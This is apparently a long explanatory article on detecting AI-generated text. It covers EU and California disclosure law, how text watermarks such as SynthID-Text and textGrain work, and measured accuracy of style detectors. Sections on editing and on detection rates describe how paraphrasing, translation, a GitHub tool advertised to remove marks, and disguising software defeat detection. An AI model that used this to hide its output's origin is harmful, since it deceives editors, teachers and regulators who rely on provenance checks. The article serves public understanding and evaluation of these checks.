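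California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, does not cover text. It requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool for such content. Lawmakers later moved its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. Californians may still get marked text if providers find it simpler to use the same system everywhere.

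### What the laws cannot reach

Anyone can download an open model and run it on a laptop. The Commission treats a model on its own as a component and doesn't require its publisher to add marks, though a complete open-source chatbot must produce them. Even if the publisher supplies watermarking software, the person running the model controls how it picks words and can usually leave the watermark out. Someone who runs the model for private purposes also has no duty to disclose that the text is AI-generated.

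Foreign providers are another gap. Article 50 applies to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output, but the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not by itself trigger the duty. Suppose an author in Brazil writes an article with a local chatbot that isn't offered in Europe and submits it to a French journal. The provider probably hasn't broken the law, even though the journal has received unmarked AI text.

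Some providers will ignore the rule. Fines and orders to withdraw a system are a real threat to a company with European customers and offices, but much less of a threat to a website whose anonymous owners sell unmarked essays from outside Europe. Signatories to the Code promise not to sell or promote tools for removing marks, but this doesn't bind anyone else.

For these reasons, a missing mark is only limited evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 submissions are AI-generated, 60% of those come from systems that mark their text, and the detectors find 90% of the marks and wrongly flag 0.1% of human texts. They flag 540 AI texts and 9 human ones, so about 98% of the flags are correct. They miss the other 460 AI texts, so about 5% of unflagged submissions are AI-generated, compared with 10% of all submissions. Authors who want to hide their use of AI will prefer systems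 that don't mark text. If this reduces the marked share to 20%, about 8% of unflagged submissions will be AI-generated, and an editor will learn almost nothing from a missing mark.

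## Watermarks in text from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Text in a chat window can't hold signed metadata, so companies that have to mark it under Article 50 hide the mark in the choice of words. Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. Anthropic started with Claude in August 2026, and OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT in October. Their methods differ, but all rely on the fact that a language model usually has several acceptable next words and picks one at random. A company that controls the random numbers behind those picks can later check whether a passage matches them.

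### How SynthID-Text marks a passage

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model draws one token according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, changes only the draw. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe it in roughly these steps:

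1. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities instead of one.
2. It computes a score for each candidate from a secret key, the candidate itself and the few tokens before it. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always produce the same score.
3. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament, in which the one with the higher score advances. The winner goes into the text.
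4. To test a passage later, a detector that holds the key recomputes the score of every token and takes the average. Ordinary text averages what chance would produce, and watermarked text averages more.

Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* calls the scoring rule a "g-function" and says the software works with any language model without changes to it.

The tournament doesn't push the model towards odd words, at least in the setting that companies report using. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) has an example sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, and the software draws two candidates. Both are "overcast" 36% of the time, both are "grey" 16% of the time, and they differ the other 48%. On average, the scores favour neither word, so each wins half of the mixed pairs.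 "Overcast" therefore appears in the text 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, just as it would without a watermark. Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free. SynthID-Text also has a setting that does shift the probabilities and gives a stronger signal.

### One round with scores of 0 and 1

The strength of the signal depends on how often the candidates differ. Take the simplest version, with two candidates, one round, and scores that are 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both do, which happens a quarter of the time, so it scores 1 with probability 3/4. If both draws produced the same token, there is only one score, and it is 1 half the time. Let *d* be the share of positions at which the candidates differ. The chance that the winner scores 1 is then

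¾·*d* + ½·(1 − *d*) = ½ + *d*/4

A passage of *n* ordinary tokens contains about *n*/2 ones, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √*n*/2. The watermark adds *n·d*/4 ones on average. Dividing these extra ones by the standard deviation shows how far watermarked text stands out from chance:

*z* = *d*·√*n* / 2

For 200 tokens, the standard deviation is about 7.1. About 1% of ordinary passages of that length contain 117 or more ones, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag passages with at least that many.

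| Share of positions where candidates differ (*d*) | Expected ones in 200 tokens | *z* | Share of marked passages that the detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 7.1 | nearly all |
| 0.48 ("overcast" or "grey" every time) | 124 | 3.4 | about 86% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 1.4 | about 18% |

No real text reaches the first row, which would require endlessly many equally good words at every position. The last row is closer to code or a list of facts. If the model gives one token a 90% chance, two draws agree at least 81% of the time, so *d* is below 0.2. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Newton's *Principia*, and only "Mathematica" can come next. The model also has no real choice after "2 + 2 =".

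Longer passages are easier to detect, but the improvement is slow because the evidence grows with the square root of the length. At *d* = 0.2 the detector needs about 1,000 tokens to catch 80% of marked passages. A 150-word news item about the stroke drug, full of names, doses and dates, would be among the hardest texts to mark, and it is also the kind the magazine's editor most needs to check.

SynthID-Text normally runs several rounds to strengthen the signal, but more rounds don't help when only one word fits. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks adjacent tokens in pairs, so the detector can use the choice available across both. It reports better detection with no loss of quality.

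### Does the watermark damage the text?

When Anthropic announced its watermark, many Claude users objected that it would make Claude's code worse. Outsiders can't test this on Claude, because Anthropic has not released the same answers with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues instead ran the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

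Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same random seed (the starting point for the random numbers), and once without it from a different seed. The third answer shows how much two unwatermarked answers normally differ. Nemecek and colleagues decided beforehand what would count as no difference. For prose, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, had to stay within 5%, and a judging model that was not told which answer was watermarked had to pick the watermarked one between 45% and 55% of the time.

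Watermarking had little effect on the quality of prose in this test. Perplexity changed by 0.3% on both models, while on Llama a new seed alone changed it by 1.5%. The judge, a language model, rated most pairs a tie, and the watermarked answers had win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. These ratings are weaker evidence of how human readers would judge the text, although Google found no difference when it compared ratings from Gemini's users.

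The code test used 364 programming problems with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs worked, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% worked with the watermark and 63.8% without it, a small loss that probably isn't due to chance. The margin of error extends slightly beyond the five-point limit that Nemecek and colleagues had set, so the true loss might be slightly more than that.

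Detection on code was barely better than guessing. Given one watermarked program and one ordinary program, the detector would score the watermarked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the main problem with marking code is detecting the mark, which the law obliges providers to make possible. That overstates the legal problem, since the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking.

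### How the three companies use watermarks

Google added SynthID-Text to Gemini's consumer products in 2024 and tested it on nearly 20 million live answers. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Google published only the aggregate result, so nobody outside the company can confirm it.

Anthropic uses a version of the same method and traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 have carried the mark from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models as far back as Opus 3, though the mark may be unreliable under some settings for six of the older models. Anthropic added the watermark to comply with European law, but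 Claude's text carries it worldwide, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region.

OpenAI took longer. It had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an account of internal documents that helps explain why. In a 2023 survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not, and 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations. The first concern is weaker now that the law requires OpenAI's main rivals in Europe to mark their text too.

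OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would get the mark in the EU over the following weeks, and that ChatGPT leaves it out by default elsewhere. Rijo also reports that developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on in any country, but only for some models. The Boston student's ChatGPT essay will therefore normally have no watermark.

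### What textGrain changes

If a fixed key and the preceding words fully determine the next token, the model gives much the same answer each time someone asks the same question. SynthID-Text reduces this repetition by drawing its candidates at random. OpenAI's method sets an explicit limit on how much of the randomness the key may replace.

At each position, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random values, one row per block. It picks a column and makes blocks with high values in that column more likely and the others less likely. It balances these changes so that each token keeps its original probability on average over the columns. It then draws a block, and a token within it, using fresh random numbers independent of the key. A setting called β fixes the share of the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable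 the next token is, that the key uses up. At β = 0 there is no watermark. To test a passage, the detector looks up the table value for each token's block, converts it into a score and adds up the scores.

In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) calculated how much harder this design makes detection. Let *n* be the number of tokens in the text, *ε* the share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing, and *Δ* the probability that the next token is not the model's most likely one. In very long texts, detection succeeds when *n·ε²·Δ²* is large for textGrain and when *n·ε²·Δ* is large for Gumbel-max, an older distortion-free scheme. Since *Δ* is less than 1, textGrain needs more text. If *Δ* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, textGrain needs about four times as many tokens and Gumbel-max about twice as many.

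Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to the fixed number of columns in textGrain's table. They built a toy scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable in a case where textGrain's watermark disappears. With a fixed number of columns, OpenAI's method of adding up the scores works wherever detection is possible at all, but with a different test the rate of missed watermarks would fall faster as texts get longer. These results hold in the limit of very long texts, so they don't give a detection rate for a 400-token essay.

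### How often the detectors find the mark

Rijo reports the detection rates OpenAI published for a false positive target of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The rates were "substantially lower" on mathematics, which fits the arithmetic above.

Mistral, a French AI company, published *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's grace period for older systems ended. Mistral picks a hidden set of keys at random for each request, so that repeated questions get varied answers. Its detector, TextOrca, computes the chance that unmarked text would match the keys as well as the passage does. Mistral compares this to generating coin flips from a secret number. The flips can be replayed later, and an ordinary coin would match 12 given flips only once in 4,096 tries. In Mistral's tests, the detector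 found the mark in 91% to 95% of 256-token answers at a false positive target of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's.

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2026) compared several watermarking schemes, adjusted so that each reduced the variety of the model's output by the same amount. The comparison was done at Meta, which has its own watermark.

| Tested by | Scheme | Length in tokens | False positive target | Marked texts detected |
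|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| Sander and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| Sander and colleagues | textGrain | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| OpenAI, as reported by Rijo | textGrain | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| OpenAI, as reported by Rijo | textGrain | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| Mistral | Keyrings | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

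SynthID-Text scored 39% and 89% in two tests at 200 tokens, and the higher score came from the stricter test. Sander and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, and different questions. Nemecek and colleagues used a detector that takes a plain average, although Google also distributes a trained one. The same method can therefore look weak or strong depending on the set-up, so figures from different companies' blogs can't be compared directly. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral each tested several schemes, and each found its own to be the best or tied for best.

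Watermark detection may also work less well in a live service than in a laboratory test. Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them and replaces those that don't fit. With the usual methods, the replacements, about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. Sander and colleagues found that detection then fell from 89% to 50% for SynthID-Text and from 89% to 67% for textGrain. OpenAI's method for textGrain kept detection at 84% but made generation less efficient.

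OpenAI's figures for 200-token texts (80% detection, 1% false positives) are the same as in the earlier base-rate example. If one text in a hundred came from ChatGPT, only 45% of the detector's flags would be correct. With Mistral's figures, this would rise to about 90%, if the 0.1% false-positive target holds outside the laboratory.

### What editing does to the mark

Editing weakens the signal because a person's replacement words are not chosen using the key. Each replacement also weakens the signal in the words that follow, because a token's score depends on the tokens before it. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests, the detection rate dropped to 17% after 25% of the words had changed.

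Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark, but a full rewrite will. Nemecek and colleagues reviewed published studies of similar schemes, which broadly agree. In those studies, watermarks survive small edits and mixing with human text as long as enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing by another model weakens them substantially, and translation destroys them.

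In August, Claude users were claiming both that anyone could remove the watermark and that nobody could avoid it. A tool advertised as removing it collected more than 10,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. According to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to forbid removal in their terms of service. Such a clause will deter students less than companies that could lose contracts.

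### What the companies promise and what outsiders can test

Anthropic gave five assurances about its watermark: readers can't notice it, it has no practical effect on quality, it adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, it contains no identifying information, and it survives light editing. Nemecek and colleagues asked what it would take to settle each one.

Outsiders can test only the assurance about characters and tokens on Claude itself, and it holds when they inspect the text and count the tokens Anthropic bills for. They can test quality, visibility and survival under editing by using the published method on other models, as Nemecek and colleagues did, but Claude's watermark may have a different strength. Testing these properties on Claude would require matched answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports a score instead of a yes or no.

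The assurance that watermarks don't identify users is the hardest to check. SynthID-Text stores nothing about the user in the text. But if a company gave each customer a different key, it could find out who had generated a passage by trying every key until one matched. The text would look the same either way, so nobody could tell from experiments on it whether a company does this. Nemecek and colleagues don't accuse Anthropic of using such keys, but they point out that neither the company nor its critics can prove whether it does.

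They also found that no company discloses how often it leaves text unmarked. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where an exact output is required, but it does not give a threshold or say what share of its output is unmarked.

They propose five remedies:

1. Companies release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score and the cut-off for a verdict.
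2. Companies disclose their settings, including the strength of the mark and the share of each kind of output that goes unmarked.
3. Accredited auditors inspect how companies manage their keys and how often their detectors err, and people can dispute a result without depending on the company alone.
4. Everyone tests watermarks under one protocol, with separate results for each language and type of text.
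5. All providers' detectors accept text through a common interface and return a score with a stated error rate.

A company could carry out the first two on its own, and cheaply. The fourth would have prevented the confusion between 39% and 89%. The first has a drawback that Nemecek and colleagues say little about. If a detector shows everyone its exact score, someone disguising AI text can check whether the disguise worked. They allow for giving scores only to accredited testers, which would avoid most of that problem. The third and fifth need institutions that don't exist yet, though the Code of Practice already obliges its signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2027. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared the available methods with the EU's four criteria, which include interoperability, and none met all four.

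### Who can use the detectors

The public still can't check a text for these watermarks. Aaronson, whose proposal started the approach, told the news site EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, along with some companies that must check their own output. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for signed metadata in files, but it doesn't help with pasted text.

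Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's watermark detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation. OpenAI keeps it off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives.

Google has released detection software for SynthID-Text that sorts texts into watermarked, unwatermarked and uncertain. It works for people who run their own models with their own keys, but it can't find Gemini's watermark without Gemini's key. In September, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no public tool that could test either company's deployed watermark.

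The editor of the health magazine could therefore probably get access to Claude's detector and might get access to OpenAI's. An author whose article she rejected would have more trouble. If he thinks the flag is wrong, he has to rely on a detector that the company built, calibrated and controls.

Some schemes would let more people test for a watermark. Sander and colleagues use two keys. They suggest that a company could publish one, so that anyone could run a weaker test, and keep the other secret for a full check. The company could also use the secret key to detect attempts to tamper with the public signal.

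### What a mark proves, and what its absence proves

A detected watermark is evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words. Anthropic says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature in the text. The risk is fairly small for proofreading, since nearly all the words are still the person's and a handful of corrections may not be detected.

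Translation is a more serious problem, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. Suppose a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. The European Commission doesn't require a mark on translations, but Claude adds one anyway. The detector would give her paper the same result as one that Claude had made up.

The advertised false positive rates don't cover text that a person wrote and a model then edited. Companies calculate those rates for text with no watermark, and edited text can contain one. Nobody outside the companies knows how often detectors flag this kind of text. Watermark detectors have an advantage over style detectors because a company can set the false positive rate for unmarked text in advance by choosing the cut-off.

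A missing watermark proves much less than a detected one. The passage may be too short or too factual, someone may have edited it, or it may come from an older model or from ChatGPT outside the EU. It may also come from another company's model, which Claude's detector would miss because it has the wrong key. Suppose that 10% of submissions are ChatGPT text, edited enough that OpenAI's detector catches only 17% of those submissions. If the detector finds no watermark in a submission, the chance that it came from ChatGPT falls from 10% to about 8.5%.

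## Detectors that judge text by its style

Unlike a watermark detector, a style detector needs no key, so in principle it works on text from any model, including one running on a laptop. But testers can measure its false positive rate only by running it on texts whose origin they know.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model mostly writes tokens to which it gives a high probability. The simplest detectors therefore run a passage through a model and add up the logarithms of the token probabilities. The closer the total is to zero, the more predictable the passage and the more it looks like machine output. But people write predictable text too, and a model may have memorised famous texts. In 2023 several news outlets reported that detectors were flagging the US Constitution as AI-generated.

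DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and others at Stanford published in 2023, compares a passage with altered copies of itself. A Hoover Institution account of a talk by Mitchell explains the idea, which comes down to four steps:

1. A language model computes the log probability of the passage.
2. Software makes many copies of the passage, each with slight changes of wording.
3. The model computes the log probability of each copy.
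4. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the passage's own figure. A large drop suggests a machine wrote the passage.

If a machine-written passage scores −300 and its altered copies average −320, the drop is 20. A human passage might score −340 and its copies −343, a drop of only 3. Machine text tends to be at a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely, while changes to human text can make it more or less likely. Mitchell calls the sharpness of the peak "curvature".

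DetectGPT is slow because the model has to score every copy. Later detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT avoid the copies, but their published results have not held up well. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one, so 50% is guessing. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) lists an AUROC of 99% reported by Fast-DetectGPT's developers, and 84%, 55% and 46% from three other teams.

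*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why detectors that judge text by its style can fail. On one of its test sets, seven detectors that measure how predictable a text is scored between 43% and 69%. A plain probability total was higher for AI text than for human text in 78% of pairs when the AI text came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, but in only 3% when it came from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, whose text almost always looked less predictable than human text. The paper's own detector scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the previous token, and measures whether the extra context helped more than expected under the model. It scored 94% on the same texts. But averaged over three test sets, it caught only 80% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 5%. If one text in a hundred were AI-generated, only about 14% of the texts it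 flagged would be.

### Training a classifier

Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin, three of the best-known commercial detectors, use classifiers, neural networks trained on large numbers of human and AI texts. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram collects human texts and has language models write a close match for each, so that the network can't rely on differences in topic or length. Pangram then finds human texts that the network wrongly flags and trains on those too, which lowers the false positive rate.

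The research group Epoch AI writes that GPTZero relies on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies through the text. The peer-review paper instead describes a neural classifier trained end to end. Epoch AI's description may be out of date, since the company became known in early 2023 for the predictability-based method.

A classifier can use any pattern that separates the human-written text in its training data from the AI-generated text, without anyone having to specify the pattern. It therefore beats a fixed formula on text similar to its training data, but it may do much worse on a new genre or on text from a new model.

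### What a percentage means

Schnell's warning that a percentage can mean several things applies to the leading products. GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is AI-written, human or mixed, and reports the most likely category. Turnitin's percentage is the share of a paper's prose that its model attributes to AI. Pangram's version 3 labelled text as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and version 4.1 also estimates the AI share. These shares are estimates, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns against treating Pangram's percentages as independently established proportions of AI text.

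A high score does not mean that the detector is unlikely to be wrong. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran three commercial detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, and on matching passages from four AI models. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 14 of the human passages. It flagged the same share whether the cut-off was 0.1 or 0.9, so all of those passages scored at least 0.9, and a teacher who acted only on scores that high would still have accused their writers.

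A detector's scores for different genres aren't comparable. Pangram's best cut-off for separating human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

Creo and Ranganath imagine a professor who accuses a student because a detector showed "95% AI" and then can't explain the number at a hearing. Their own detector, TELL, marks suspicious phrases and gives a reason for each, which a student could at least dispute. It caught 64% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, against 58% for Pangram's EditLens model, so the explanations did not make it less accurate.

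### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance, *TV*, between human and AI text. Any set of possible texts contains some share of all AI texts and some share of all human texts, and *TV* is the largest difference between those two shares that any set can produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

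A detector picks out one such set, the texts it flags. Its detection rate *s* can therefore exceed its false positive rate *f* by at most *TV*:

*s* ≤ *f* + *TV*

Applying this at every cut-off gives their bound on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + *TV* − *TV*²/2

If the total variation distance (*TV*) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that *TV* will shrink as models get better at imitating people, until even the best possible detector does little better than guessing.

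Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that *TV* grows with the amount of text. If a trait appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, and the sentences don't otherwise differ, *TV* for a single sentence is 0.2. A detector that counts the trait over 25 independent sentences, with a 1% false positive rate, catches roughly a third of AI texts, and over 100 sentences it catches about 96%. So detection is possible in principle unless AI and human text are exactly alike.

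The two results are compatible; they differ in how much text the checker has. The amount of text needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, as it does for watermarks. If better models or rewording halve the gap to 55% against 45%, the same detector needs about 400 sentences, far more than a student essay contains. Sentences by one author also resemble each other, so each new one adds less evidence than the calculation assumes.

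The bound also gives the minimum *TV* needed to reach a given AUROC. Tang and colleagues' AUROC of 94% requires a *TV* of at least 0.66 on those texts. Human and AI text were therefore far apart even where older detectors did no better than chance, so a detector's failure doesn't prove that the texts are indistinguishable.

### The early tests

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified the eighth-graders' essays almost perfectly but flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged were unusually predictable, which suggests that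 the detectors penalised a limited vocabulary.

A second experiment supports this explanation. False flags fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when it simplified the American essays. The sample was small and the detectors are now obsolete, but the study is still the main reason people expect style detectors to be unfair.

RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, tested robustness on a much larger scale. It contains over six million AI texts from 11 models in eight genres, many of them altered to evade detection. The 12 detectors tested were easy to fool with such alterations, unfamiliar models and even changes to the settings that control how a model picks its words.

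### False positives on human writing today

Pangram and GPTZero claim to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human texts as AI-written, and Turnitin has claimed the same for papers in which it attributes at least a fifth of the text to AI, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). These figures come from the companies' own tests. Other researchers usually test detectors on text that predates ChatGPT. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used abstracts from the journal PNAS, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used web pages from before AI text became common. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026)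 used the most varied collection, including essays, news and fiction, but one coauthor works at Pangram.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram's false positives | GPTZero's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0 | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages of about 500 words | 0 | 0 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0 | 0 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 1 (0.02%) | not tested |
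| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 (0.01%) | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | 0 | not tested |

A detector that makes no mistakes on *N* texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/*N*, or 0.6% for Epoch AI's test and 0.03% for Desai and colleagues' test. But the six tests together are strong evidence that Pangram rarely flags English prose that people wrote without AI. Other products do worse. Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 passages, including 10% of the fiction.

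The vendors may have trained their classifiers on some of these published texts, which would make the detectors look more accurate than they are. The admissions essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* are a useful check because they were private. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT. Its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken a language test. This is the best evidence here that the bias Liang and colleagues found isn't inevitable.

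Turnitin similarly says that its detector wrongly flags non-native writers significantly more often than native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). None of the tests in the table includes Turnitin, so the only evidence here is the company's own statement. The paper also mentions anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic writing for AI, which is a reason to test for that separately.

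The direction of the bias may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native writers, the reverse of the English result. A detector that flags predictable text would be more likely to flag the native writers.

Short texts are harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages.

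### How much AI text gets through

Commercial detectors nearly always catch text that a current model wrote from a short prompt and someone submitted unchanged. Epoch AI generated 297 passages with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from prompts of a few words. Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10%, Originality.ai 18% and GPTZero 11%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33.

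A new model can also cause a sudden drop in detection rates. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 PNAS abstracts, and trained their own detectors with a false positive rate of 1%. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually caught over 85% of the next model's rewrites. But such detectors caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Both models used a markedly different vocabulary from their predecessors. Detectors trained only on the newest models caught almost no text from GPT-4.

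An institution might try to solve this by running a separate detector for each model. When Nakajima and Mizuno did this for 23 models, at least one of the detectors wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 21%. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

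Pangram's version 3.3.2 had the same weakness. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. It also missed 45% of health abstracts but only 27% of those in the social sciences, which makes it less useful to a health magazine. Its flags were still strong evidence, because it very rarely flagged human text. If 1% of submissions were Muse-Glimmer rewrites and the rest were human, about 91% of its flags would be right. Pangram retired that version at the end of September, so these figures may not hold for its successor.

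Deliberate rewording reduces detectors' accuracy the most. Karr and colleagues put AI-rewritten abstracts through commercial software that disguises AI text, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of them. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas had tested a different disguising product and found that Pangram still caught nearly all long passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Neither result shows how future versions of the detectors or the disguising software will perform. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the disguised abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless to someone trying to cheat.

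### Text that people and AI wrote together

Clean tests compare purely human text with purely AI text, but many real documents are mixtures. Karr and colleagues took 306 abstracts from 2013–15, none of which Pangram or GPTZero had flagged, and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. When abstracts from 2023–25 were given the same treatment, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero 49%.

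Karr and colleagues conclude that people who edit honestly with AI risk punishment more than people who cheat with disguised text. The comparison is a bit unfair to the detectors, because the study's prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, not just for grammar corrections. An institution that bans AI rewriting would consider these flags correct, but one that allows it can't use the detectors to tell permitted use from forbidden use.

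Before any rewriting, Pangram flagged 15% of the recent abstracts, from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. It had flagged none of the older ones, so most of these flags probably reflect real use of AI. But nobody knows whether or how the authors used it, and people's own prose may also have become more like that of chatbots since 2022.

Desai and colleagues try to separate wording from ideas, since a person may write up a model's ideas in her own words, or a model may polish a person's ideas. They gave leading general-purpose models a plain prompt asking who supplied a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. When the ideas were human and the prose was AI-written, the best models identified the prose correctly 77% to 81% of the time. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts because its definitions differ from those of the benchmarks. The benchmarks count any text that has passed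 through a model as AI prose, and one set includes texts in which a typical edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing.

A model's ideas were harder to detect when a person had done the writing. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised them 98% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 62% and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. An examiner might care most about this form of AI use, but only Claude Fable 5.2 detected it reliably.

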